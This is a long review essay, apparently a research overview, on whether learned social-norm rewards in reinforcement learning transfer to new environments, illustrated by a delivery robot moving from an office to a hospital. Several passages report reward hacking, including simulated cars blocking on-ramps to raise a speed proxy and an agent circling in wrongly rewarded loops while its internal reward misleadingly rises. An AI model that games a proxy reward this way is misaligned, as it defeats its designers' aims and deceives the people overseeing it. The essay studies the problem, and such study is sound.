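# Do learned norms transfer? Generalization of norm objectives beyond their training environments

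## Norms as a learned second objective, and what transfer means

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Designers usually build this signal to measure how well the agent does its job. A delivery robot, for instance, might earn a point for every parcel delivered and lose a fraction of a point for every second on the way. This task reward does not account for the people the robot passes, so researchers add a second signal, a norm reward, which scores how well the agent's conduct fits the social norms around it. A computer model learns the norm reward from human behaviour or human judgement. Few agents will operate only where the training data was collected, so it matters whether the norm reward still scores conduct correctly elsewhere.

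Agents do not seem to learn social norms from task training alone. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One agent optimised only the task reward. The other was also rewarded for predictable outcomes, alignment of values and awareness of who held the advantage. The second agent did about as well as language-model agents working from the same principles, but the first did not. The study used a single game, and the researchers had worked out the principles beforehand, so the result supports adding a second term to the reward but does not settle whether an agent can learn that term from people.

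Suppose a robot spent a year delivering post around an office and learned corridor manners from the staff: pass on the right, keep more than a metre from anyone walking, never roll between two people who are talking, and let people out of the lift before going in. Its owner then moves it to a hospital.

### The agent and its two rewards

Researchers describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. A state *s* is everything that matters at one moment, including where the robot and the people are, how fast the people are walking, and what is in the tray. An action *a* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turn, slow down or wait. The dynamics give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, such as where the robot is likely to stop if it brakes on this floor at this speed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement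 Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) also counts the likely starting states as part of the dynamics, so a robot that begins its rounds in a different wing faces new dynamics even if nothing else has changed. The reward assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

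With a norm reward added, the agent maximises

R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + w · R_norm(s, a)

where the weight *w* fixes how much task performance the agent should give up for a better norm score. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, illustrate the split with a post-office robot. It earns task reward for stamping forms, and norm reward for helping a customer, which is no part of its job. The person who designs the task can then concentrate on forms and leave manners to the other term.

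Other researchers formalize the same idea differently. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a fixed penalty from the task reward each time the community sanctions the agent by publicly marking its move as a violation. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is that the norm holds. Breaking a rule that the agent thinks has an even chance of being in force is therefore penalized half as much as breaking one it is sure of.

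The weight *w* deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Suppose a short cut through a waiting area earns a robot 3 points of task reward by saving time, but loses 4 points of norm reward because the robot has to squeeze past people in chairs. With *w* at 0.5, the short cut scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the robot takes it, but with *w* at 1 it scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the robot goes around. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that the two rewards may be on different scales and that their sum is hard to tune, which can produce an agent that is neither polite nor able to finish the task. They had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent trains on the task reward alone and the norm score re-ranks its candidate actions at every step.

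Even a correct norm reward can produce bad conduct if its weight relative to the task reward is wrong for the setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, where politeness matters less than arriving. With a weight suited to delivering office mail, the robot would wait behind a slow walker and deliver the drug late.

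### Where a norm reward comes from

Demonstrations, the oldest source, are recordings of people or other agents behaving as the norm requires. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from them a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, did this for a small simulated emergency, a grid of 36 cells with a fire extinguisher in one corner and six lost people. The task reward was 0.1 for each step spent at the extinguisher and nothing for a rescue. The norm of helping came from 50 demonstrations, which the researchers generated with a second agent trained to save as many people as possible. A known weakness of this method is that several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, so the recordings alone do not identify the true one (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Al Nahian and colleagues add that demonstrations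 may fail to convey how much it matters *not* to do something. For example, a year of video of courteous office staff contains no barging, so it gives no direct evidence of how bad barging is.

Pairwise preferences ask less of people. They watch two short stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties their choices to a hidden score:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

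If A scores one point higher than B, people should pick A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Learning adjusts R until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lets the agent act on the current reward estimate, has people compare pairs of segments from its behaviour, and refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Since the clips show the agent's own behaviour, the data can cover situations that no demonstrator would have entered. Comparisons can also set the relative weight of the two rewards. In the emergency grid, Peschl and colleagues needed 25 answers from a simulated expert to reach the trade-off the expert wanted, though 10 gave a reasonable one.

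A classifier trained on judgements takes a description of an act and returns a verdict, so it needs no demonstrations or clips from the task. Al Nahian and colleagues used one trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence is already labelled. Given a line about a boy who does his chores before he plays, the classifier returns one number for "acceptable" and another for "unacceptable", and the agent's training can use either the first number or the difference. Such a model, trained on broad data before anyone has a task in mind, is called a normative prior. Every use of it involves transfer from the start, and if the agent is a robot, something has to describe its movements in words before the classifier can judge them.

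All three sources reflect the views of whoever supplied the data. If only the fourth-floor staff rated the robot's clips, the robot learns their norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews much of this work, notes more generally that norm learning depends heavily on the quality and representativeness of the evaluators. It also warns that agents trained on such rewards tend to find loopholes, ways to score well that defeat the purpose of the norm.

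### What a social norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm bears directly on transfer. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule is a social norm for a type of situation in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it, and that enough other people expect them to follow it and may be ready to punish those who don't. People who lose either belief no longer prefer to follow the rule. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last person on earth. A broken chair would still exist in its corner, but the norm of truth-telling would be gone, because nobody would be left to hold the beliefs that sustained it.

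Norms in this sense apply to particular situations and groups. A norm of returning favours may not apply if the favour was a bribe, and the rules for allocating donor organs differ from those for allocating places on a doctoral programme. On Bicchieri's account, people compare a new situation with ones they remember and follow the norm that goes with the closest match, mostly without thinking about it.

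A learned norm reward, R_norm(s, a), takes a state and an action as inputs. These don't include what the people in the corridor expect of one another, unless the designers have added some information about it. The omission did no harm in the office because expectations stayed much the same from day to day, so the model could treat them as constant. People in the hospital have different expectations, but the robot's sensors may not register any difference.

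Engineers use "norm" more loosely than Bicchieri does. She would class passing on the right as a convention, since nobody loses by it and everyone just wants to do what the others do. She keeps "social norm" for rules that require people to give something up, such as waiting so that someone else can go first. The robotics literature calls both of them norms, and a corridor robot needs both. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can see, whereas Bicchieri allows for social norms that nobody enforces. She observes that people living abroad are slow to learn what is forbidden because they hardly ever see anyone do it, and without sanctions newcomers learn little even by trial and error.

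Social norms also differ from preferences, laws and moral norms. A preference is one person's liking and does not depend on what others do. Bicchieri, for example, brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does. Laws are explicit state rules with stated conditions and formal penalties, so a robot's designers can look them up. Moral norms resemble social norms, but people treat them as unconditional. People tolerate "nobody else pays" as an excuse for unpaid dues, but they don't accept other people's cruelty as an excuse for being cruel.

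A fixed safety constraint, such as a ceiling on how hard the robot may push against a person, should hold whatever the people nearby expect. Designers often write it as a limit that the agent must respect rather than a term to trade off against the task. But writing a constraint as a limit does not guarantee that what it forbids is fixed. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harmfulness, but they measured harm with a model fitted to people's comparisons, which can misjudge an unfamiliar case as any norm model can. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also notes that the limit applies to expected harm and that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets it.

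### Five kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it operates in later. The hospital involves at least five such shifts.

The robot encounters new states that the office recordings did not cover, such as a room with a drip stand, a bed with a patient in it, or someone lying on the floor. The norm model will still return a number for these states, because it is a function that returns a number for any input.

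The robot may also get a new task. Carrying emergency drugs instead of post changes how courteous it can be. It also takes the robot to other places, at night and in a hurry, so a change of task often brings new states. How far the robot should stay from people also depends on the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* suggests that a delivery robot should stay further from people than a robot that is guiding them.

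New dynamics are easier to overlook. Polished floors and a tray full of fluids lengthen the robot's braking distance, so a speed that was considerate in the office now alarms people, even though the norm (don't frighten people) is the same. Doors and lifts also behave differently. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes a real 300-pound delivery robot, Moxi, that often got lost in the corridors of a hospital near Seattle and went back and forth in front of the lift doors.

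A norm may also have to transfer to new people, who have their own expectations. The navigation guidelines give the example of a robot that may need to drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with an identical floor plan. The side on which people pass each other also depends on local custom, and surveys have measured how much many other norms vary between settings and cultures.

New partners are the people and machines the robot has to coordinate with, as distinct from those whose standards decide what counts as polite. Suppose office workers stepped aside for the robot, but now nurses walk straight on, visitors stop suddenly, and a second robot from another maker waits for everyone. If both robots learned to yield, they can wait at a doorway indefinitely, even though each has a perfect norm score.

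In the model, new partners are a special case of new dynamics, since other agents help determine the next state. New states and new dynamics mostly don't change which behavior is right, so they test whether the learned function still identifies it. A new population, however, can change which behavior is right, and no amount of extra data from the office would reveal that. New tasks fall somewhere in between, because many norms allow for the agent's task. A real move combines all of these changes, which is one reason failures in the field are hard to trace to a cause.

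### Moving the reward or moving the policy

The owner could carry over either the finished policy or the learned reward to the hospital. In policy transfer, the owner copies the policy into the new robot. In reward transfer, the owner copies only the reward, and the robot works out a new policy from it on site.

The usual argument is that a learned reward transfers better than a learned policy. Villin and colleagues describe a policy copied from an expert as tied to the dynamics it was trained under, while a reward can in principle apply under others. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a small change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a policy useless without changing its purpose, and that the reward may only need to be extended to any new states. In experiments that support this argument, Fu, Luo and Levine recovered rewards from which agents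 could learn new policies in environments that differed considerably from the original (*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). However, mathematical proofs, including those in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), show that such transfer cannot be guaranteed for a wide class of methods.

Villin and colleagues train an agent on the learned reward in each new environment and score its behaviour with the *true* reward. They measure success by how far this score falls below the best possible score there, taking the worst shortfall over a set of environments. The calculation needs the true reward, so it works in simulation. In a hospital, ratings by staff and patients would have to substitute for the true reward.

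Reward transfer also has a hazard that the usual argument leaves out, which is that training afresh on a norm reward tends to produce behaviour that exploits the places where the reward is too lenient. If everyone in the office recordings was on their feet, the model may have learned to penalise closeness only to upright figures. A copied policy would then behave haphazardly around wheelchairs, but a robot trained afresh on the same reward would learn to squeeze past them routinely because doing so carries no penalty.

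### Wrong judgement and wrong action

When the robot cuts someone off, the norm model may have wrongly scored the manoeuvre as acceptable. Alternatively, it may have scored the manoeuvre correctly, but the policy went ahead anyway because *w* was too low or because training never found the better route.

Li and colleagues built a test that separates learning a norm from following it. In NormGym, a newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café, that enforces one of 50 deliberately arbitrary rules. It has 200 steps to infer the rule from what others do and who gets sanctioned, and then faces new episodes in which it can't revise its belief. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without a violation. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the rule and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. In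 layouts it had not seen before, the figures were 40.7% and 88.7%. Most of the failures therefore came from not knowing the norm, though the model still failed in a little over 9% of episodes in familiar layouts when it had been told the rule. Changing the layout lowered success by only a few points in either condition. However, NormGym's sanctions are public and immediate and its rules never change, so norms are easier to learn there than in a real setting such as a hospital corridor.

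The owner of the delivery robot could run a rough version of the same check by showing staff recorded hospital encounters, asking which were rude, and comparing their answers with the norm model's scores. If the answers and scores disagree, the model is misjudging the encounters, and raising *w* will only make the robot follow the wrong norms more closely. If they agree and the robot is still rude, the next things to check are the weight and the policy.

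## What mathematics says about carrying a learned reward to a new environment

Suppose a corridor in the office ends in two doors. Turning left leads to room A, which the robot may enter, and turning right leads to room B, which it may not. In every recording the staff turn left. The recordings fit a reward of one point for turning left, but they fit a reward of one point for being in room A equally well. More recordings from the same building would not help, because both rewards give every action there the same score. If the rooms swap places, so that left leads to B, a robot with the reward for being in A turns right, into the permitted room, while a robot with the reward for turning left enters the forbidden one.

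A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to determine it. Behaviour alone never determines a reward completely. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) note in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Whether a learned reward transfers therefore depends on whether all the rewards that fit the same data would lead to the same behaviour in the new environment.

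### Potential shaping

Many of these rival rewards come from a single operation. To describe it we need the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. A point that arrives one step later counts as γ points now, and a point that arrives two steps later counts as γ². Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add a term to the reward for moving from state *s* to the next state *s′*:

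R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains a bonus when it arrives in a state with high potential and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment.

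In the two-door corridor, suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 point for its stay in room A, after which the episode ends. If room A has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0, the step into A earns 0.9 and the stay earns 1 − 1 = 0. Without the potential, the visit is worth 0.9 from the corridor because the 1 point is one step away. Adding the potential leaves that value unchanged.

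So far this is harmless, because the 0.9 is attached to entering A and would still apply if the room were moved. But a norm reward of the form R_norm(s, a) has no input for where the robot ends up. It can only assign the 0.9 to turning left in the corridor, which always led to A in the old building, so that building's floor plan becomes part of the reward.

### Why no guarantee covers every change

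*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, works out how far this ambiguity extends under the three usual assumptions about demonstrators: that they always act optimally, that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, or that they maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can. Under either of the last two assumptions, unlimited data from one environment determine the reward well enough to rank every possible policy correctly *in that environment*.

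The guarantee no longer holds once the dynamics change. Under each of the three assumptions, some rewards that perfectly fit the data lead to the wrong policy in the new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank policies in the same order, to 1, the maximum. Under the new dynamics, some pairs of rewards that fit the old data differ by 1, however small the change is and even if it affects only one state.

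Their example is a slippery floor, where a robot that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 point for each of these landings. Another might give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per attempt, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the robot on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands directly to the right, the first reward gives it 1 point and the second gives it −1.

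A similar result holds for the discount factor. Suppose a robot can go straight through a waiting area or take a detour around it, and we add 0.9·X to the reward for starting the detour and subtract X from the reward for finishing it one step later. For someone who discounts at 0.9, the two changes cancel out. For an agent that discounts at 0.95, the detour's value changes by (0.9 − 0.95)·X. If X is 100, that is a loss of 5 points, which may be enough to send the robot through the waiting area. A wrong guess about the demonstrators' discount factor causes similar errors. Skalse and Abate observe that researchers tend to pick the factor rather arbitrarily, and that people don't seem to discount at a constant rate.

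These worst-case results prove that bad rewards fit the data, but not that a learning method will choose one. The reward with −1 in the middle and 2 on the diagonals would be an odd choice. Skalse and Abate show that some of the negative results no longer hold if the learner considers only a restricted class of rewards, such as those given for a single transition. This helps only if the true reward is in that class.

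### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues use a restriction of this kind. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. Their theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and that all states in the training environment are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and transfers to any dynamics. They also prove that a reward disentangled for *all* dynamics must depend only on the state.

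The corridor illustrates the argument when each action has a definite outcome. Rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by a shaping term γf(s′) − f(s), for some function f. A state-only reward has one value for the corridor, whichever way the robot turns, so the shaping term must be the same for A and B, which means f(A) must equal f(B). If links like this one connect every state, f is the same everywhere and the shaping term is a constant. The reward for turning left is excluded from the start because it isn't a reward on states.

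This solution has a drawback for norms, because many of them concern how a person does something. A robot can end up in room A whether it knocks first or barges in, so the state alone doesn't distinguish the two. A designer could add the last action to the state, so that "in A, having knocked" differs from "in A, not having knocked". But then "having just turned left" is part of the state as well, and the original ambiguity returns. In the old building the robot is never in B having just turned left, so nothing links that state to the others and the theorem no longer applies.

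Researchers disagree about how demanding the linking condition is. *f-IRL* (2020), which proves the same kind of guarantee for another learning method, calls it mild. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes environments that meet the condition and still fail to yield a disentangled reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a replacement. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Fu and colleagues, trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses its output to reward the agent. Let P be the table of probabilities that the optimal policy leads from each state to each other state, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The new condition is

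rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Wherever the agent starts, optimal behaviour must eventually bring it to the same part of the environment. The corridor meets this condition if both rooms lead back to it, but not if both are dead ends.

P is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. They draw each row from a distribution that favours no destination, and prove that the condition holds with high probability as the number of states grows. They conclude that poor transfer in practice comes from the training algorithm. They recommend recovering the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current behaviour, then training in the new environment with one that reuses old experience. This combination transferred better in simulated mazes and with a four-legged robot whose legs they disabled or lengthened.

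The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than that. In a random matrix of this sort, almost any state can lead to almost any other in one step, whereas a robot in a building can reach only the next stretch of corridor. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to a few obstacles, but in their simulations the measures of the safety margin drift as the barriers get wider. The rank condition also doesn't guarantee transfer. If a robot on a circular track arrives at the next station whatever it does, the rank condition holds, but the robot's behaviour carries no information about its reward, so every reward fits and nothing ensures that the learned one will transfer.

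### Watching people under several dynamics

Data from a second environment can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward. If the robot's owner also records staff in a building with the rooms swapped, the recordings will show them turning right, so the reward for turning left will no longer fit the data. Earlier theorists had proved that a learner can identify a reward up to a constant from two experts who share it but act under suitably different dynamics, provided that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly.

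Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this proviso matters, using an environment with two states and two actions. The true reward gives 1 point for being in one of the states. The actions have no effect on where the first expert goes and only a very slight effect on where the second goes. Formally, the two dynamics differ enough to satisfy the older condition. But both experts also look almost optimal under the exact negative of the true reward, and no finite set of recordings can establish that an expert is exactly optimal rather than almost optimal. An agent that trains on the negated reward in a third environment, where its actions do matter, performs badly.

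They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the two dynamics. It is zero if both leave the same rewards indistinguishable, even after setting aside the harmless constant, and it grows as their ambiguities overlap less. If each expert's behaviour falls at most ε̂ short of the best possible according to the learned reward, then an agent that trains on this reward under *any* dynamics falls at most ε short according to the true one, where

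ε = ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ/2))

and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times worse. In a simulated grid with wind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then tested the learned reward in a south wind. Transfer improved as the wind, and with it the angle, grew stronger.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also have a theorem for a single expert, which shows that the learned reward transfers to *similar* dynamics with an error that grows with the difference. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that there is no guarantee for even the smallest change, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be. When the environment changes only slightly, a misleading reward must contain enormous values to do harm, like the X in the detour, and the limit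 excludes them. Such a limit seems a reasonable assumption for norm rewards.

Other assumptions are harder to meet. The experts must share one reward, visit every state with some minimum probability, and choose every action at least occasionally, including rude ones. The constants can also be huge. For the most common model of how randomly experts act, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ measures the randomness. With R and τ both 1 and γ at 0.9, this factor is almost half a billion. That is the worst case, and results in the grid experiments were far better, though they used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert.

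Villin and colleagues try to reduce the number of demonstrations needed by letting the learner choose which environments they come from. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that how randomly the expert acts is known. After the warm-up, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term for aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations in the available environments don't reduce this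 term.

In one experiment the learner could choose among 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. It often picked unsolvable mazes, where an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random and so shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues also tested rewards on 1,000 dynamics that the learner had never seen. After training on a varied set of ten environments, the worst shortfall was 12.6 hundredths of a point for the version without warm-up and 19.6 for cycling. It was 24.4 for a reward learned in only one environment and 20.0 for a policy copied from one environment. The copied policy also beat the single-environment reward when the ten environments were more evenly spread, with a worst shortfall of 15.1 against 18.2. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than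 policies therefore did not hold here for rewards learned in one environment, and an office robot would normally learn in just one.

### Constraints instead of rewards

Norms often forbid something, so some researchers infer a constraint from the demonstrations and leave the task reward to the designer. A constraint doesn't need a new weight for each task, because no amount of task reward can outweigh it. But it would also stop the robot with the emergency drug, so this strictness is an advantage only for norms that no task should override.

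If people passed up a route that would have served their task better, the learner concludes that something forbids it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes this inference rigorous for cases in which the learner knows the task's objective and the system's dynamics. The method generates trajectories that serve the task better than the demonstrated ones, treats them as unsafe, and infers which states must make them so. It recovers a part of the constraint that is guaranteed to be correct, and it applies across different dynamics.

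With one task, however, the inference tends to forbid too much. It can even forbid everything the expert did not do, as Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. If the staff's only recorded errand runs from the post room to the desks, and they never cut through the kitchen, the kitchen looks forbidden. Recordings of people fetching coffee would correct this. Kim and colleagues therefore look for one constraint that explains behaviour across many tasks, such as a kitchen robot's duty not to break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In simulated control tasks, they learned tighter constraints from the more varied demonstrations. Extra tasks help with inferring constraints as the second building helps with inferring rewards, but they vary what people are trying to do instead of what their actions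 cause.

Learned constraints have transferred between robots with different bodies. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and imposed it on the same robot with two legs disabled, and on a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. Only agents under this constraint reached expert-level performance. Agents under constraints from two rival methods earned less reward than an agent that ignored constraints in training. The experiment was well suited to transfer, though, because it assumed the constraint belongs to the environment and binds every agent equally, like a speed limit.

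*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows why other constraints may not transfer as well. The failure set contains the failures themselves, such as the robot touching a patient. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure has become unavoidable, such as being half a metre from the patient at full speed. Careful demonstrators avoid the whole tube, so the learner recovers the tube, and its size depends on how quickly the demonstrating machine can stop. A constraint learned from an office robot with good brakes would be too lax for a robot carrying a tray of fluids, which has to stop more slowly. Transferring a constraint the other way would make the office robot more cautious than it needs to be. As with the reward for turning left, the old dynamics have become part of what the robot learned.

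Direct comparisons between the two approaches are inconclusive. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner could express the constraint as a correction to the reward, which is an easier problem. They derive conditions under which an inferred constraint leads to near-optimal behaviour in a new environment, and their experiments show a trade-off between a method's simplicity and how well its results generalise. The theory of rewards also doesn't automatically apply to constrained settings. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that once safety constraints are present, behaviour may no longer determine the reward, even up to potential shaping.

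### One true reward and one list of states

Every theorem above assumes that a single true reward explains all the data and still holds in the new environment. This is often false for social norms. Suppose the two-door example has a second building, where turning left leads to B and local custom makes B open to visitors and A private. People turn left in both buildings. The learner now has data from varied dynamics, which should help according to the theorems, but a reward for turning left fits everything it has seen and a reward for being in A does not. In a third building with the first one's floor plan and the second one's customs, the reward for turning left leads the robot into a private room.

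One could keep the assumption by making local custom part of the state, so that "in A, where A is private" and "in A, where A is open" have separate values. A single reward could then be correct in every environment. But the robot cannot turn an office into a hospital, which violates the linking condition of Fu and colleagues, and the office recordings contain no visits to states with hospital customs, which violates the requirement that experts visit every state.

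Skalse and Abate also analyze only single-agent settings and leave multi-agent ones to later work, so their results don't directly cover a change of partners.

The theorems also assume that the old and new environments share the same list of states, so they don't cover the hospital's drip stands and occupied beds. Defining the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance and speed, partly solves this, because the reward can then assign a value to a bed once those features are measured. That value will be right only if the designer's features include what matters about beds. The guarantees of Villin and colleagues allow for such features, but in their experiments every state had its own separate feature, so the learner couldn't use what it learned about one state to infer anything about another.

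## Simulated worlds: when the task leads to states the demonstrations never showed

Even when the old and new environments have the same states, a learner seldom has data on all of them. Recordings of considerate office staff contain few violations, because people who follow a norm rarely do what it forbids, so the norm model's scores for violations are mostly guesswork. This does little harm while the robot runs the staff's errands the way the staff do. But the robot's own task reward may favour places the staff had no reason to enter, and training then tends to settle on violations that the norm model scores as less serious than they are.

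A few examples of the right kind would solve this problem, but people who follow the norms don't provide them. Non-identifiability, by contrast, persists even with unlimited data.

Suppose the robot can carry post across the hospital by two routes. Route A, a service corridor, earns a task reward of 10 and disturbs nobody. Route B, through a ward where patients are asleep, is quicker and earns 14, but its true norm cost is 8. The office demonstrations never showed anyone wheeling a trolley past a sleeping patient, so the norm model has no relevant data and returns a cost of 1. With the weight *w* at 1, route B's true value is 14 − 8 = 6, less than route A's 10, but the robot computes 14 − 1 = 13 and goes through the ward.

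| Weight *w* | Route A | Route B, true norm cost | Route B, learned norm cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 12 | 13.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| 5 | 10 | −26 | 9 |

The robot takes route B whenever *w* times the route's norm cost is less than the 4 points it gains on the task. With the true cost, that happens when *w* is below 0.5, and with the learned cost, when *w* is below 4. Between 0.5 and 4, the robot therefore wakes patients it would have avoided waking if it had used the true cost. Below 0.5, it would go through the ward even with the true cost.

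A weight above 4 keeps the robot out of the ward, but it distorts other choices. For example, a route past some desks has a task reward of 13 and a norm cost of 2, which the model has learned correctly. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowers this route's score from 11, the best of the three, to 3, so the robot goes the long way round to spare people a trivial disturbance. If the learned cost of the ward were 0, no weight would keep the robot out.

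The model will also rate some unfamiliar routes as worse than they are, but the robot avoids those and takes the ones rated as better than they are. So the model's errors don't cancel out over the routes the robot chooses, even if they do over all routes.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, such as ordinary human behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount where the base policy rarely goes. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic simulator, the true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate among human drivers. An agent controlling a few autonomous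 cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving could not have revealed the flaw.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) tested a learned social reward in unfamiliar layouts and also found a clear case where it breaks down. The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with three randomly placed obstacles and one green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 points, and the environment offers no other reward. A simulated caregiver adds 0.4 points whenever the learner reaches the green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square because walking there now only loses points.

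Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore gave the learner a second neural network, trained on the caregiver's past rewards to predict the reward for any action in any state. Once the caregiver leaves, these predictions replace the missing rewards. A learner with this internal reward kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

In the transfer test, agents trained with the caregiver for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle, then moved to grids with five. One agent continued to learn from its internal reward for another 6,000 episodes. A "frozen" agent kept its old policy, and an "oracle" agent continued to learn from the caregiver's real rewards. Each agent's score was the reward the caregiver would have given it in 100 held-out episodes. The agent with the internal reward did significantly better than the frozen one and not significantly worse than the oracle.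 The pattern held in hand-built layouts with five obstacles, except one where every agent was already near the maximum.

Here a transferred reward beat a transferred policy, but the conditions were favourable. The caregiver gives a reward only for reaching the green square, which looks the same however many obstacles surround it. Extra obstacles therefore make the route harder to find but don't change what should be rewarded. The data also covered an unusually wide range of states. Because the caregiver responded to the learner's own behaviour, including its aimless wandering early in training, the data included many states that a competent demonstrator would never have entered. With ten runs per condition, the lack of a significant difference from the oracle doesn't establish that the transferred reward performed equally well.

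The internal reward failed when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the original data. After the caregiver left, the agent reached the green square less often even as its internal reward rose, so anyone monitoring only that reward would have concluded that the agent was improving. The agent had found loops that the network wrongly rewarded, and it circled in them without reaching the goal.

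Another of their experiments comes closer to a social norm. A boulder blocks a second agent's path, and the caregiver rewards the learner when the second agent reaches its goal. With the internal reward, the learner kept clearing the path in new grids after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that rewarding the learner for moving the boulder might be more natural, but that a simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal.

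### New layouts from the same generator

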